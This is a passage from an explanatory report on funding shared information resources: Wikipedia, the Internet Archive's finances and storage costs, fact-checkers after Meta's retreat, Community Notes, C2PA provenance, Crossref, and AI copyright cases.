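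Joshua Gans reaches a more hopeful conclusion in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (2024). He considers people who contribute to a shared resource because they care about its quality, but who also free ride on one another. When an AI trained on their contributions can supply similar ones, people have more reason to make the contributions that take more effort, and the overall quality rises. On an encyclopedia, AI might write the routine entry on a village while a volunteer goes to the county archive.

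The two models differ mainly in where the AI's output goes. In Gans's model it joins the shared resource and benefits everyone, while in Acemoglu and his co-authors' model it goes to one person as private advice and adds nothing to the shared resource. Both happen in practice, but a chatbot conversation is private unless somebody publishes it.

AI text that reaches Wikipedia does not necessarily improve it. A draft generated in seconds can take an experienced editor an hour to check, particularly if its references look real but are not. In August 2025 English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators quickly delete articles that show clear signs of unreviewed AI writing. Gans's argument works only if checking a machine's contribution takes volunteers less work than writing it themselves. Many volunteers are also hostile to AI, a hostility Henner calls "strategic malpractice". When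 the volunteers' newspaper reprinted Henner's essay, it added a note that Henner had used a language model to help write it, and advised anyone offended by this not to read on.

The foundation could also spend more on keeping its volunteers. A 2026 proposal in the newspaper The Signpost asks it to spend a quarter of its revenue on supporting the community and making contributing sustainable. The foundation's reported spending on volunteer support already exceeded that share in 2024–25, at $60.4 million or 29 per cent of revenue, but the category also covers lawyers, lobbying and communications, and grants came to only 14 per cent. In May 2026 the foundation disbanded the team that built features requested by editors, and some editors began to organise a strike.

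Paying editors directly might achieve little. People who write for the satisfaction of giving may not want a wage, and a payment per article would attract the machine-written drafts that volunteers are struggling to check. In Gans's otherwise optimistic model, a platform also gets less for each dollar it spends on encouraging people to contribute once AI can contribute too.

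## The Internet Archive and the cost of keeping records

The Internet Archive also relies mainly on donations, but it spends only about an eighth as much as the Wikimedia Foundation, and it can't put off its main task. Volunteers can leave an encyclopedia article alone for years without losing it, but the Archive has to keep moving its saved copy of a web page from 1999 to new disks, even if nobody reads it, or the copy will disappear. Many of the people who will need that copy are too young to donate or not yet born.

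The Archive's best-known collection is the Wayback Machine, where anyone can look up more than a trillion saved web pages by address and date. The Archive also holds scanned books, old sound recordings, software and television news.

### From one founder to many donors

Brewster Kahle, a computer engineer, founded the Archive in 1996 along with Alexa Internet, a company that measured web traffic. Alexa copied web pages for its own business, and those copies were the Archive's first collection. In 1999 Amazon bought Alexa for $250 million in shares, and a foundation that Kahle runs has supported the Archive since. @jeffrey (2026), in *Internet Archive*, a working dossier of public records, could not establish how much of the Archive's total support came from Kahle. For tax purposes the Archive was a private foundation, the category for charities with few donors, until 2017, when it had enough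 other support to qualify as a public charity.

The tax filings that ProPublica's *Internet Archive* collects, with figures for 2024 from the dossier, give this picture:

| Year | Gifts and grants | Fees for services | Total income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $8.0 million | $9.4 million | $17.5 million | $16.4 million |
| 2019 | $29.1 million | $7.6 million | $36.7 million | $37.3 million |
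| 2022 | $23.1 million | $6.8 million | $30.5 million | $25.8 million |
| 2023 | $16.1 million | $7.3 million | $23.7 million | $32.7 million |
| 2024 | $18.3 million | $7.4 million | $26.8 million | $23.5 million |

The fees come mostly from other libraries. Some pay the Archive by the page to scan their books, and the Archive keeps a copy. Others subscribe to Archive-It, which saves the websites they choose and had more than 800 partner institutions by 2021. This solves part of the free-rider problem, because a university that wants its own books scanned has to pay, and the public gets the Archive's copy as a by-product. But the fees have not grown, and they cover only what a paying library picks. Many of the customers also depend on taxes, so a cut in library budgets can reduce the Archive's income too.

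Gifts have therefore paid for all of the growth, and they vary a lot from year to year. They fell by almost half between 2019 and 2020. In 2024 a single grant of $6.6 million for Open Library, the Archive's book-lending service, made up more than a third of the year's gifts. Without it, the surplus of $3.3 million would have been a deficit of about the same size. Foundations also tend to pay for new projects. The Knight Foundation gave $1 million to expand the television news collection, and the Mellon Foundation gave $1.9 million to train public librarians in web archiving. Grants like these seldom pay to replace disks ten years later.

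The Archive has almost no savings. It earned $40 from investments in 2022 and $656 in 2023. At the end of 2024 its assets exceeded its debts by less than $1 million, enough to cover about two weeks' spending, whereas the Wikimedia Foundation could cover about 17 months. According to Grantable's *Internet Archive*, which is based on the newest filing, the Archive spent $27.8 million in 2025 and took in $23.7 million. Its debts therefore probably exceed its assets again.

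### What it costs to keep a file for ever

A printed book can sit on a shelf for a century with little attention, but digital files need constant care because drives fail and become too small to justify the space and electricity they use. Archives usually replace hard drives after about five years. *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal et al., 2012) describes three ways to pay for this. A library can rent storage, but it may lose the data if it misses the rent. A company can store files for free and earn money from advertisements, as Google does with email, but it has little reason to keep files that nobody opens. Or a depositor can hand over a file with an endowment large enough to pay for its storage from then on.

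Suppose a file costs *c* to keep this year and the cost falls by a fraction *k* every year. Next year's bill will be c(1 − k). If the endowment earns a return of *r* above inflation, it needs c(1 − k)/(1 + r) today to pay that bill. The deposit for each later bill is smaller than the one before by the same factor, (1 − k)/(1 + r), so all the deposits together add up to a finite sum:

capital needed = c(1 + r)/(r + k)

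For a collection that costs $100 to keep this year and an endowment that earns 2 per cent, the answer depends heavily on *k*:

| Yearly fall in storage costs | Capital needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | $243 |
| 20% | $464 |
| 10% | $850 |
| 5% | $1,457 |
| None | $5,100 |

For about thirty years the price of disk space fell by 30 to 40 per cent a year, so an archive that could afford to keep a file for a few years could afford to keep it permanently. In 2010 Princeton University offered permanent storage for a single payment of twice the initial cost. If a drive lasts five years and prices fall by 30 per cent a year, the second drive costs a sixth as much as the first, and all the replacements together cost a fifth as much. The payment would then leave plenty for electricity and staff. If prices fall by 10 per cent a year, the replacements together cost 1.4 times as much as the first drive, before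 interest, and the payment is too small.

David Rosenthal, an engineer who worked on digital preservation at Stanford University's libraries, was sceptical of such offers. Rosenthal (2014), in *Talk at FAST BoF*, reported a simulation in which the endowment needed was about the same for any annual price fall between 30 and 40 per cent, but rose quickly below 20 per cent and had doubled by 10 per cent, much as in the table. He argued that the era of rapid price falls was over, and this has held up. The amount of data that fits on a given area of disk has grown by only about 11 per cent a year since around 2010, according to Rosenthal (2026), in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*. That would cut the cost per terabyte by about 10 per cent a year, so $850 is a better guess than $464.

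The formula also assumes that *r* and *k* never change, and Rosenthal and colleagues warn against planning on a constant interest rate. Suppose the $850 endowment has paid its first bill, and storage costs then double for two years before returning to their old path. The endowment spends an extra $171 in those two years and loses the interest on it, so it runs out after the thirteenth annual payment instead of lasting for ever. A similar shock occurred in 2011, when floods in Thailand destroyed about 40 per cent of the world's capacity to make disk drives. Prices nearly doubled, and more than two years later they were still far above where they would otherwise have been.

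An endowment also covers only what the archive already holds. If a collection grows by 17 per cent a year while prices fall by 10 per cent, the bill rises by about 5 per cent a year. No sum invested at 2 per cent could pay that for ever, so the archive would need a new deposit with each addition. Collecting adds a further cost. In some of the studies that Rosenthal and colleagues reviewed, half of the lifetime cost of preserving a file came at the start, from selecting, copying and describing it.

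### The storage shortage of 2026

Storage prices rose steeply in 2026 because companies building AI data centres were buying so much of the supply. According to StoreHub (2026), an American project that assesses research on data storage, hard drives went from just over $6 a terabyte in mid-2025 to more than $15 in mid-2026, and flash storage went from about $115 to about $500. Server memory rose from $4,100 to $14,400 a terabyte within nine months. The two largest makers of hard drives had sold nearly all their 2026 production in advance, and buyers were waiting more than a year for the large drives that data centres use.

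Kahle told 404 Media, for *The AI Hard Drive Shortage Is Making It More Expensive and Harder*, that the drives the Archive prefers, which hold 28 to 30 terabytes, were either unavailable or very expensive. The Archive had more than 210,000 terabytes of material and was adding over 100 terabytes a day. Kahle said it had found ways around the shortage so far, but that they took time and money.

By a rough estimate, the extra cost is serious but bearable. The 210 petabytes probably include duplicates, since the dossier lists the collection at 99 petabytes in 2024. If the Archive keeps two copies of each day's additions and replaces a fifth of its drives every year, it needs about 115 petabytes of new drives a year. At StoreHub's prices, these drives would have cost about $0.7 million in mid-2025 and about $1.7 million a year later. The difference is nearly 4 per cent of the Archive's spending,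 although a charity without a long-term contract probably pays more than large buyers do.

Drives are also the easiest part to endow. At the 2026 price, replacing a fifth of the existing drives costs about $630,000 a year, and if that cost falls by 10 per cent a year, the formula gives an endowment of about $5 million. But Rosenthal (2025), in *Archival Storage*, stresses that disks and tapes are a small part of an archive's costs, and salaries do not fall with the price of storage. An endowment to pay for everything the Archive does, at 2025 levels and with no fall in costs, would need about $1.4 billion, more than eight times the Wikimedia Endowment.

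The Archive could rent storage instead. At the 2025 prices Rosenthal lists, Amazon's cheapest archival service would hold 100 petabytes for about $1.1 million a year. Getting the data out again would cost nearly $5 million, more than four years of storage fees. The service is cheap partly because users wait hours for a file, but readers expect an old web page to load in seconds.

Smaller archives are less able to adjust. Mark Phillips of the University of North Texas helps run the End of Term Archive, which saves American government websites when one president replaces another. Phillips told 404 Media that the price of memory and flash storage had made the team rethink how much server capacity to buy.

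### Two copyright lawsuits

The Archive's largest financial risk has come from copyright law. It used to lend scanned books through controlled digital lending, which let one reader at a time borrow a scan for each printed copy that the Archive or a partner library owned. In March 2020, when the pandemic closed libraries, it dropped that limit. It restored the limit in June, but by then Hachette and three other large publishers had sued over both the ordinary and the emergency lending.

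The Archive argued that its lending was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the copyright owner's permission. In March 2023 a federal judge rejected the argument for both kinds of lending. An appeals court agreed in September 2024, and in December the Archive decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court. It may no longer lend the publishers' books in full if they are on sale as e-books, and it has withdrawn about half a million titles.

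The Archive also paid the publishers a sum that neither side has disclosed. It lost $9.0 million in 2023, and its debts rose from $3.1 million to $20.1 million. The dossier suggests that the judgment explains the loss, which is plausible. But the Archive's assets also rose by $9.3 million that year, so about half of the new debt seems to have brought in money, as a loan would. Impala's *Internet Archive*, another summary of the filings, lists most of the debt under "other liabilities". These fell from $18.0 million to $7.3 million in 2024, while the Archive's cash fell by $6.2 million. The lawsuit was therefore probably expensive, but outsiders cannot tell how much it cost.

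In August 2023 Universal, Sony and other record companies sued the Internet Archive over its Great 78 Project, which digitises old 78 rpm records. American law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each wilfully copied work, without proof of any loss. The companies listed 2,749 recordings, so damages could have reached $412 million, about fifteen years of the Archive's spending. The two sides settled in September 2025 on confidential terms.

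Damages that grow with the number of works copied are especially dangerous for an archive, because a good archive copies as many works as it can and its income doesn't grow to match. Neither case concerned the Wayback Machine, but it belongs to the same organisation as the books and the records, so a large enough award over Frank Sinatra recordings could have closed it too. The Archive could limit this danger by moving the web collection into a separate charity, but that charity would need its own donors and would duplicate some administration.

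### News publishers block the Archive

As AI companies began to copy news sites without paying, many publishers blocked their crawlers, and some then blocked the Archive's too. In the Nieman Lab investigation *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) counted 382 news sites that disallowed at least one of the Archive's crawlers, 342 of them local. Nearly all were American, and many belonged to five of the seven largest owners of local newspapers in the United States, including USA Today Co. and McClatchy.

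The count had been 241 in January, but the increase partly reflects a wider search. In May, Deck and Tameez checked more sites and added a crawler they had since confirmed was the Archive's. The list also includes a crawler name that the Archive says it doesn't use, so a few of the blocks may have no effect, though they still show that the publishers intended to block the Archive.

Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive's copies rather than from their own sites. No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that this has happened. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, called the concern "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). He wrote that the Archive limits how fast anyone can download pages and watches for scraping, and offered to work with publishers on better controls. The Archive's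 terms of use allow only scholarship and research.

The publishers have a reasonable case even without proof of copying. A newspaper that hopes to sell its articles to AI companies has to block every way of getting them for free, and a rule in the Archive's terms of use will not stop a company that ignores such rules elsewhere. Publishers had complained about the Archive before AI because its free copies of old articles compete with the paid archives some newspapers sell. The data journalist Meredith Broussard told Nieman Lab that AI was "the catalyst for the latest skirmish in a very old battle."

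Blocking the Archive mostly hurts people other than the publishers that do it. More than 200 journalists signed a petition in support of the Archive. One of them, B.J. Mendelson, covers a part of New York State where several newspapers have closed, and he relies on saved copies of their work. Blocking also skews the historical record. Accurate news outlets block AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones, as the second section described, and if they block the Archive in the same pattern, historians will find propaganda more easily than reporting.

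Newspapers could preserve their own articles. The Archive and two journalism organisations are using a grant to train newsrooms to do so, and aim to reach 300 by the end of 2027, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). This protects articles from carelessness, but it helps less when a newspaper goes bankrupt and nobody is left to pay for storage, or when an editor changes a story without saying so and would rather not keep the first version.

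### Legal deposit

National libraries in many countries don't need publishers' permission to collect their work. Under legal deposit, which began in France in 1537, publishers must give a copy of each work to a designated library. Several countries have extended the rule to the web. Since 2013, British regulations have let six libraries copy British websites without the owners' permission, and France and Denmark have similar laws. Publishers can't sue over the copying, and taxpayers pay for staff and storage.

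In return, lawmakers restricted access. Unless a site's owner has agreed to open access, readers of the British collection must normally visit one of the six libraries, where only one person at a time can view a given page. The collection resembles a club good, except that readers pay for travel instead of membership. These limits protect publishers' income and would also keep out AI companies, but a fact-checker in Kenya can't use the collection, and nobody can link to a page in it as evidence.

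The United States has no such law for the web as a whole. The Library of Congress saves selected sites, and often needs the owner's permission to copy a site or show the copy to the public. The Internet Archive, the world's largest public web archive, is a charity with no special right to copy web pages, so it depends on fair use and on publishers' tolerance. Congress could give that right to the Internet Archive or the Library of Congress at little public expense. But an official archive has a weakness, because the government pays for the record of its own statements. The End of Term Archive exists partly because each new administration changes or deletes its predecessor's pages.

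### Shared copies

Libraries can also protect records by each keeping a copy. This is the idea behind LOCKSS, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", which Rosenthal helped to start at Stanford in 1999. Libraries that subscribe to an electronic journal store it on their own computers. The computers regularly compare their copies, and if one copy differs from the others, the computer holding it fetches a good version.

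Many cheap copies can be safer than one expensive copy. Suppose four libraries each lose their copy of a file once in twenty years, and the network replaces lost copies within the year. If the losses are independent, all four libraries will lose the file in the same year only once in 160,000 years. A single copy that is lost once in a thousand years is 160 times as likely to disappear in any given year.

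The calculation fails if one event can destroy every copy. The Archive keeps duplicates, and it has had a mirror in Egypt, but a bankruptcy or a court order against it could affect all the copies it controls. Criminals can also take a single archive offline. In October 2024 a breach exposed the data of 31 million Archive accounts, and attacks that month took its services offline for days. A ransomware attack on the British Library in October 2023 made its web archive unavailable for more than a year. Copies held by independent owners with separate budgets are less likely to be lost together, but coordinating those owners is expensive.

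CLOCKSS, a related network that publishers and libraries run jointly, shows how to preserve material that its owners don't want to give away. It stores copies of journals at twelve libraries around the world, which normally nobody can read. If a journal disappears from the market, CLOCKSS makes it free to everyone. In 2008, for instance, it released *Graft*, a transplant journal that its publisher had stopped offering.

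Publishers and libraries pay for CLOCKSS through annual fees. They keep paying, even though libraries that never joined can also read the released journals, because both groups benefit directly. A university that no longer buys printed journals wants assurance that it won't lose the ones it has paid for, and a publisher can win its business by providing that assurance. By contrast, few readers of a local newspaper's website would refuse to subscribe because nobody had made plans for its archive.

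News publishers and the Archive could still copy the arrangement. The Archive would save articles on the day they appeared but keep them closed for some years, or until the newspaper shut down. AI companies would then have no open archive copy to take, and historians would eventually get the full record. Journalists could no longer show that a page had changed since last week, unless the Archive let them check single pages on request. A closed collection would also be harder to fund from donations, since people tend to give to things they can use or see. Publishers, who already pay for CLOCKSS, or taxpayers would have to pay for it.

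## Who pays fact-checkers and provenance standards

In a survey for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 96 per cent of fact-checking organisations said that all their fact-checks were free to read. Much of their money has come from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which paid them to identify false posts.

### What Meta bought

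Facebook, as the company was then called, started the programme in December 2016, after that year's American election drew attention to false stories on its site. Dhaka Tribune's *How Meta's fact-checking program works* (2025) explains the steps. A partner such as the French news agency AFP picks a misleading claim that is spreading widely and publishes an article about it on its website. It then uses a Meta tool to link the article to the post that made the claim. Meta shows the post to fewer people, notifies users who shared it, and adds a rating such as "false" with a link to the article. If the author corrects the post, Meta lifts the restriction.

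Meta pays fact-checkers only for articles linked to posts on its own platforms, and it does not rate politicians' posts. A partner that checks a minister's post or a rumour on Telegram needs other funding for that work.

Facebook paid Full Fact, a British charity, about $171,000 for 96 checks in the first six months of their arrangement, or nearly $1,800 a check, according to Owen (2019), *After 6 months of fact-checking for Facebook, Full Fact published 96 fact-checks*. The amount still depends on how much checking Full Fact does, according to its *Funding* page, which lists £342,712 from Meta in 2025, about 11 per cent of the charity's income. Meta said in 2022 that it had contributed more than $100 million to fact-checking since 2016, Fox News reported. That is roughly $19 million a year, about as much as Meta's revenue for an hour and a half in 2021.

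One article can support labels on many posts because Meta's software looks for copies. According to a 2024 Meta report cited in *The Art of the (Platform) Deal*, a scholarly commentary, fact-checkers' ratings had pushed almost 13.9 million pieces of content down users' feeds in the European Union. Meta reversed only 1,849 of those demotions, so the labels were probably seldom wrong, although many users may not have bothered to appeal.

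### Why Meta stopped in the United States

On 7 January 2025, days before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of the company's American fact-checking programme, which closed that April. He said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" but offered no evidence, according to Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement*. The study found that fact-checks reduced engagement with false posts.

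*The Art of the (Platform) Deal* argues that Meta gave up its fact-checking programme to win favour with the new administration, and reports that Trump himself thought the decision was probably a response to his threats. The commentary also suggests that Facebook started the programme to forestall regulation. If both claims are right, Meta paid fact-checkers mainly to gain political goodwill, and stopped when they no longer brought any.

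Outside the United States, Meta renewed many of its fact-checking contracts to the end of 2026, often for much less money, so they will soon expire. Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes, a volunteer system, in 16 Spanish-speaking countries. Paid fact-checking continues there during the test, but Meta hopes the notes will make it unnecessary. The test excludes Brazil, Meta's largest market in the region. Meta says it has made no changes in other countries.

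### Fact-checkers with one main funder

The network's survey for 2025 received answers from 141 organisations, more than three quarters of its members. The network reports that grants supplied an average of 46.2 per cent of revenue, Meta 34.3 per cent (down from 45.5 per cent in 2024) and TikTok 5.1 per cent (down from 11.9). The average shares for all the sources listed add up to about 128 per cent, probably because the network averaged each source over a different group of organisations.

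Some 57 per cent of the organisations depended on a single source for at least half their income, and 34 per cent for at least three quarters. Of the 85 Meta partners that gave a figure, 38 per cent relied on Meta for more than half of their income.

Most fact-checking organisations are small. Three quarters had budgets under $500,000 in 2025, and more than a third had $100,000 or less. While 23 per cent called their finances sustainable, 67 per cent said they were vulnerable and 9 per cent said they were in crisis. More than a third cut staff. 62 per cent reported a larger audience, but this brought in little money because the articles are free.

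Meta's rules may also have influenced what fact-checkers covered. As Meta's share of revenue fell, the proportion of organisations that mostly checked political content rose from 11 to 19 per cent, while the proportion that mostly checked other online falsehoods fell from 31 to 24 per cent. The shift is consistent with Meta having paid for checks of viral rumours rather than politicians' claims, though the survey didn't cover why organisations changed.

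Fewer projects have closed than these figures might suggest. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) found that more than 30 fact-checking projects stopped in 2025 and ten started. That left 441, and 437 by June 2026, compared with about 180 at the end of 2016. One of those that closed, Logically Facts in Ireland, did so after losing its Meta and TikTok income. Nearly 160 projects, about a third of those active, were in Meta's programme in early 2025, according to the lab's *2025 census*. Most have survived so far, partly because Meta still pays those outside the United States.

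### Google's cuts and its European fund

Google was withdrawing its support at the same time as Meta, so replacing Meta's money with another technology company's would not have helped much. In 2025 Google stopped funding the fact-checking unit of the Australian news agency AAP, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). It also stopped showing fact-check summaries in its search results (Holan and Nyariki, 2025, *Google backs away from search result snippets that address falsehoods*). Fact-checkers had added ClaimReview, a standard set of tags, to their articles so that search engines could show the claim and the verdict.

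Full Fact (2025) said in October that it had received more than £1 million from Google, or from funds Google supports, in the previous year, and that Google had cut or not renewed all of it. The charity's 2024 income was £2.9 million. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* that it cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff, and now probably publishes fewer checks. The payments Full Fact lists under Google's own name fell from about £849,000 in 2024 to £360,000 in 2025. Gifts from individuals rose by only £24,000, despite a public appeal. Total income still rose slightly in 2025 because of trusts and project work, and in 2026 an American foundation gave £400,000 for a new project to test how reliable AI models are, rather than for routine fact-checking.

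Google also gave €25 million in 2021 to start the European Media and Information Fund, which the Calouste Gulbenkian Foundation in Lisbon manages with the European University Institute. According to the fund's *Annual Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025), donors have no seat on its committees and do not choose projects or research priorities. Outside experts score the applications. By March 2025 the fund had approved €18.1 million for 113 projects in 26 countries.

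Only €3.9 million of this went to fact-checking, in 60 grants averaging about €65,000. The rest paid for research, investigations and media literacy. One fact-checking grant gave Verificat, a Catalan organisation, €80,000 to check three public debates live. In an earlier trial, a candidate who realised that Verificat was checking the debate live avoided using any figures.

The fund's rules kept Google out of individual decisions but could not oblige it to give again. Google had committed to five years, and according to the 2025 report, the fund was entering its final year and looking for other donors. Grants from elsewhere may also include platform money. The International Fact-Checking Network's Global Fact Check Fund, which Google supported with $13.2 million in 2022, was still making grants in 2025. Fact-checkers that appear to have replaced Meta's funding with grants may therefore still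 depend partly on Google.

### How Community Notes works

Community Notes began on Twitter, now X, and replaces paid checkers with volunteers. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, contributors to its version write notes of up to 500 characters about a post and must link to a source. Other contributors rate each note as helpful or not, and Meta publishes it only if enough people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

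X has published the calculation it uses for this. In its basic form, the software predicts each rating as

rating = μ + a + h + pq

where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The average rating is μ, and *a* is how generous this rater usually is. The rater's position on a scale of opinion is *p*, and the note's position is *q*. The software works out both positions from past ratings, without asking about anyone's politics. The product *pq* accounts for people liking notes from their own side. What remains is *h*, the note's appeal across the divide, and X generally publishes a note when *h* reaches about 0.40.

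Suppose two camps of equal size have positions of −1 and +1, all raters are equally generous and μ is 0.5. Everyone in one camp and 60 per cent of the other find a note helpful. The average is 0.8, so *h* is 0.3 and the note stays hidden, although four fifths of the raters approve. If 95 per cent of each camp approve, *h* is 0.45 and X publishes the note. (The real calculation also lowers *h* when a note has few ratings.)

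The method makes it hard for one faction to publish notes just by outnumbering others, but it also tends to block accurate notes on the most divisive subjects, where one camp rejects the correction. *Community Notes* (2026), an opinion by the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, points out that X's method places all disagreement on a single scale. In a country divided by religion, language and caste as well as politics, a note could satisfy the main camps and still mislead people about a minority.

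One advantage of Community Notes over Meta's paid programme is that volunteers can add notes to politicians' posts. But unlike a fact-checker's rating, a note on Meta's platforms does not reduce a post's reach, and volunteers can't add notes to advertisements.

### What notes catch, and how late

Meta says that Community Notes now labels twice as many American posts a day as its fact-checkers did. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3.0 per cent of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. The equivalent figure on X was 20.5 per cent. Meta's claim and these findings can both be true if volunteers mostly write about other things. AFP's choice of posts is an imperfect measure of what matters, but the posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud.

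The other weakness of community notes is delay. LatamChequea (2025), a network of Latin American fact-checkers whose members stand to lose Meta's funding, says that a note on X takes 14 days on average to appear. Many notes may still appear within hours, but delay matters because most sharing happens early. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a note on X cut a post's reposts after the note appeared by almost half, but its total reposts by only about a tenth. Professional fact-checks can also be late because reporting takes time, so notes should be compared with the actual speed of fact-checks.

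The volunteers also depend on the fact-checkers they are meant to replace. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* cites a study by the Spanish fact-checker Maldita in which fact-checks were the third most common source in X's notes, after Wikipedia and other posts on X. Volunteers can quickly link to checks that took other people days to produce. If Meta stops paying fact-checkers, volunteers will have fewer such articles to link to. In September 2026 the Oversight Board urged Meta to keep professional checking alongside the notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

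### How a file carries its own history

Provenance standards are meant to reduce the work of checking a file by recording where it came from. The main one comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations founded in 2021. Its records are also called Content Credentials.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera computes a hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the image. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the time and the camera model, and signs the record with a secret key. A certificate in the file links the matching public key to the camera's maker.

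A picture editor at a newspaper then crops the photograph. The editing program writes a second record, which lists the crop, refers to the first record and contains a hash of the new image. It signs this record with its own key. Each later edit can add another signed record.

When a reader opens the picture, software in the browser or app recomputes the hash, which won't match the signed one if the image has changed since the last signature. The software also uses the public key to check the signature, then looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list that the coalition maintains. If the signature is valid but the issuer isn't on the list, the software can report that the record is intact but its author is unknown.

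A valid provenance record shows who signed the file and what they said had happened to it. It can't show that a photographed flood was in the town named in the caption, or that the scene wasn't staged. But it would make it harder for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated.

### Who pays for provenance, and where the record is lost

Member companies pay dues to the coalition and lend it engineers. The specification is free to read, and free software can write and check the provenance records. Organisations that use the standard bear the larger costs. A camera maker has to protect the secret key inside each device. A publisher has to obtain and renew a certificate, guard its key and change any publishing software that deletes the records when it resizes a picture. A national broadcaster can spread these costs over thousands of pictures a week, whereas a local newspaper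 with two reporters may reasonably spend the money on reporting instead.

Signers bear these costs, but readers get much of the benefit, and only if the record reaches them. A screenshot doesn't keep the record, and many platforms remove it when they compress an upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any notice, which it put in the video's description. A platform that deletes the record saves some work and loses little. A California law due to apply from January 2027 would stop large platforms from knowingly stripping such data.

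Most files have never had a provenance record, so the lack of one proves nothing. People who run AI models on their own computers can also generate pictures without signing them. Even when a picture is signed, the signature's reliability depends on the device that made it. In 2025 a user showed that one Nikon camera could sign a picture that another camera had taken, and Nikon withdrew the certificates it had issued.

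### The European marking duty

The EU's AI Act makes some companies pay for provenance. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. The mark must be as reliable as is technically feasible, taking into account the cost of applying it. Providers that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate rule requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them.

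The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027, but a provisional deal between the Parliament and the member states in May 2026 set the deadline at 2 December 2026 instead. A draft code of practice calls for more than one kind of mark, because a watermark inside the image can survive a screenshot that destroys the signed record. Google already uses such a watermark, SynthID, and staff at Full Fact, which Google no longer funds, use it to check suspicious images.

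Unlike donor funding and Meta's programme, the law puts costs on the companies that create the extra checking work. But those costs cover only marking, and a forger will use a generator that doesn't comply. The law also doesn't help newspapers sign their genuine photographs, so readers may learn that some pictures are AI-generated without learning which of the others to trust.

### When members pay for something everyone can use

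Crossref, a non-profit that twelve academic publishers started in 2000, shows that dues can pay for a free service. It registers identifiers called DOIs for articles and other scholarly works. When a publisher moves an article to a new web address, it updates the record so that links using the DOI still work. Anyone can follow a DOI or search the records for free, even if their university or publisher isn't a member.

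Crossref charges small publishers $275 a year and the largest $50,000, plus $1 to register each new journal article and 15 cents for each older one. A learned society that publishes 50 articles a year therefore pays $325, or $6.50 an article. A company at the top rate that publishes 100,000 pays $150,000, or $1.50 an article. Crossref has more than 20,000 members, so no single publisher's departure could hurt its finances as much as Meta's hurt those of some fact-checkers.

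Publishers keep paying Crossref because it lets readers use its records for free but charges publishers to add to them. A publisher without DOIs is harder to cite and loses readers when its links break. Free use also helps publishers, since every reader who follows a DOI arrives at a publisher's page. The twelve founders published enough journals to make linking to one another worthwhile even before thousands of smaller publishers joined.

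Provenance standards partly fit this model. A news agency has a reason to pay for signatures that distinguish its photographs from imitations, and readers can check the signatures for free. But the signatures are worth little to the agency until the large platforms display them. Crossref requires its members to keep their links working, whereas a platform can belong to the coalition behind C2PA and still strip credentials from uploads.

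Fact-checks fit this model much less well, because nobody will pay to register their own false claim. Fact-checkers can't fund one another either. The International Fact-Checking Network has about 180 members, and replacing the $19 million a year that Meta used to spend would cost each of them more than $100,000, more than the whole budget of over a third of those surveyed. They could more easily pay for a shared tool that saves each of them time, such as a database that shows whether someone has already checked a claim. Annual dues of $500 each would raise about $90,000, perhaps enough for one engineer.

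## Payments from AI companies

AI companies use the work of all these institutions and could afford to pay for it, but they can usually copy it for free. A company has reason to pay only if the law requires permission, if the site can block its crawler, or if the paid version is better than the free one. An institution can sell a contract for bulk access, charge for each page a crawler fetches, claim a share of the revenue from each answer, or publish licence terms that crawlers can read.

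### What the courts require

American courts have given AI companies little reason to pay for training itself. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic had made fair use of books it bought, scanned and used to train its Claude models. He found that keeping millions of pirated copies was not fair use, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle that claim. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria sided with Meta in a similar case, but only because the writers who sued had offered too little evidence that its models would hurt sales of their books. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal. Other judges don't have to follow either ruling. The settlement is a poor precedent for a free website because it concerned how Anthropic got the books.

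Neither case concerned retrieval, where a system fetches a page to answer a question. On 29 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation asked to file a brief on retrieval in the New York lawsuits against OpenAI. According to *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026), the foundation argues that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers was likely not. It also argues that copying a page from a website is not in itself a "use" under copyright law, whereas the publishers want to hold OpenAI liable for acquiring their articles. In early November the judge, Sidney Stein, had not yet decided whether to accept the brief.

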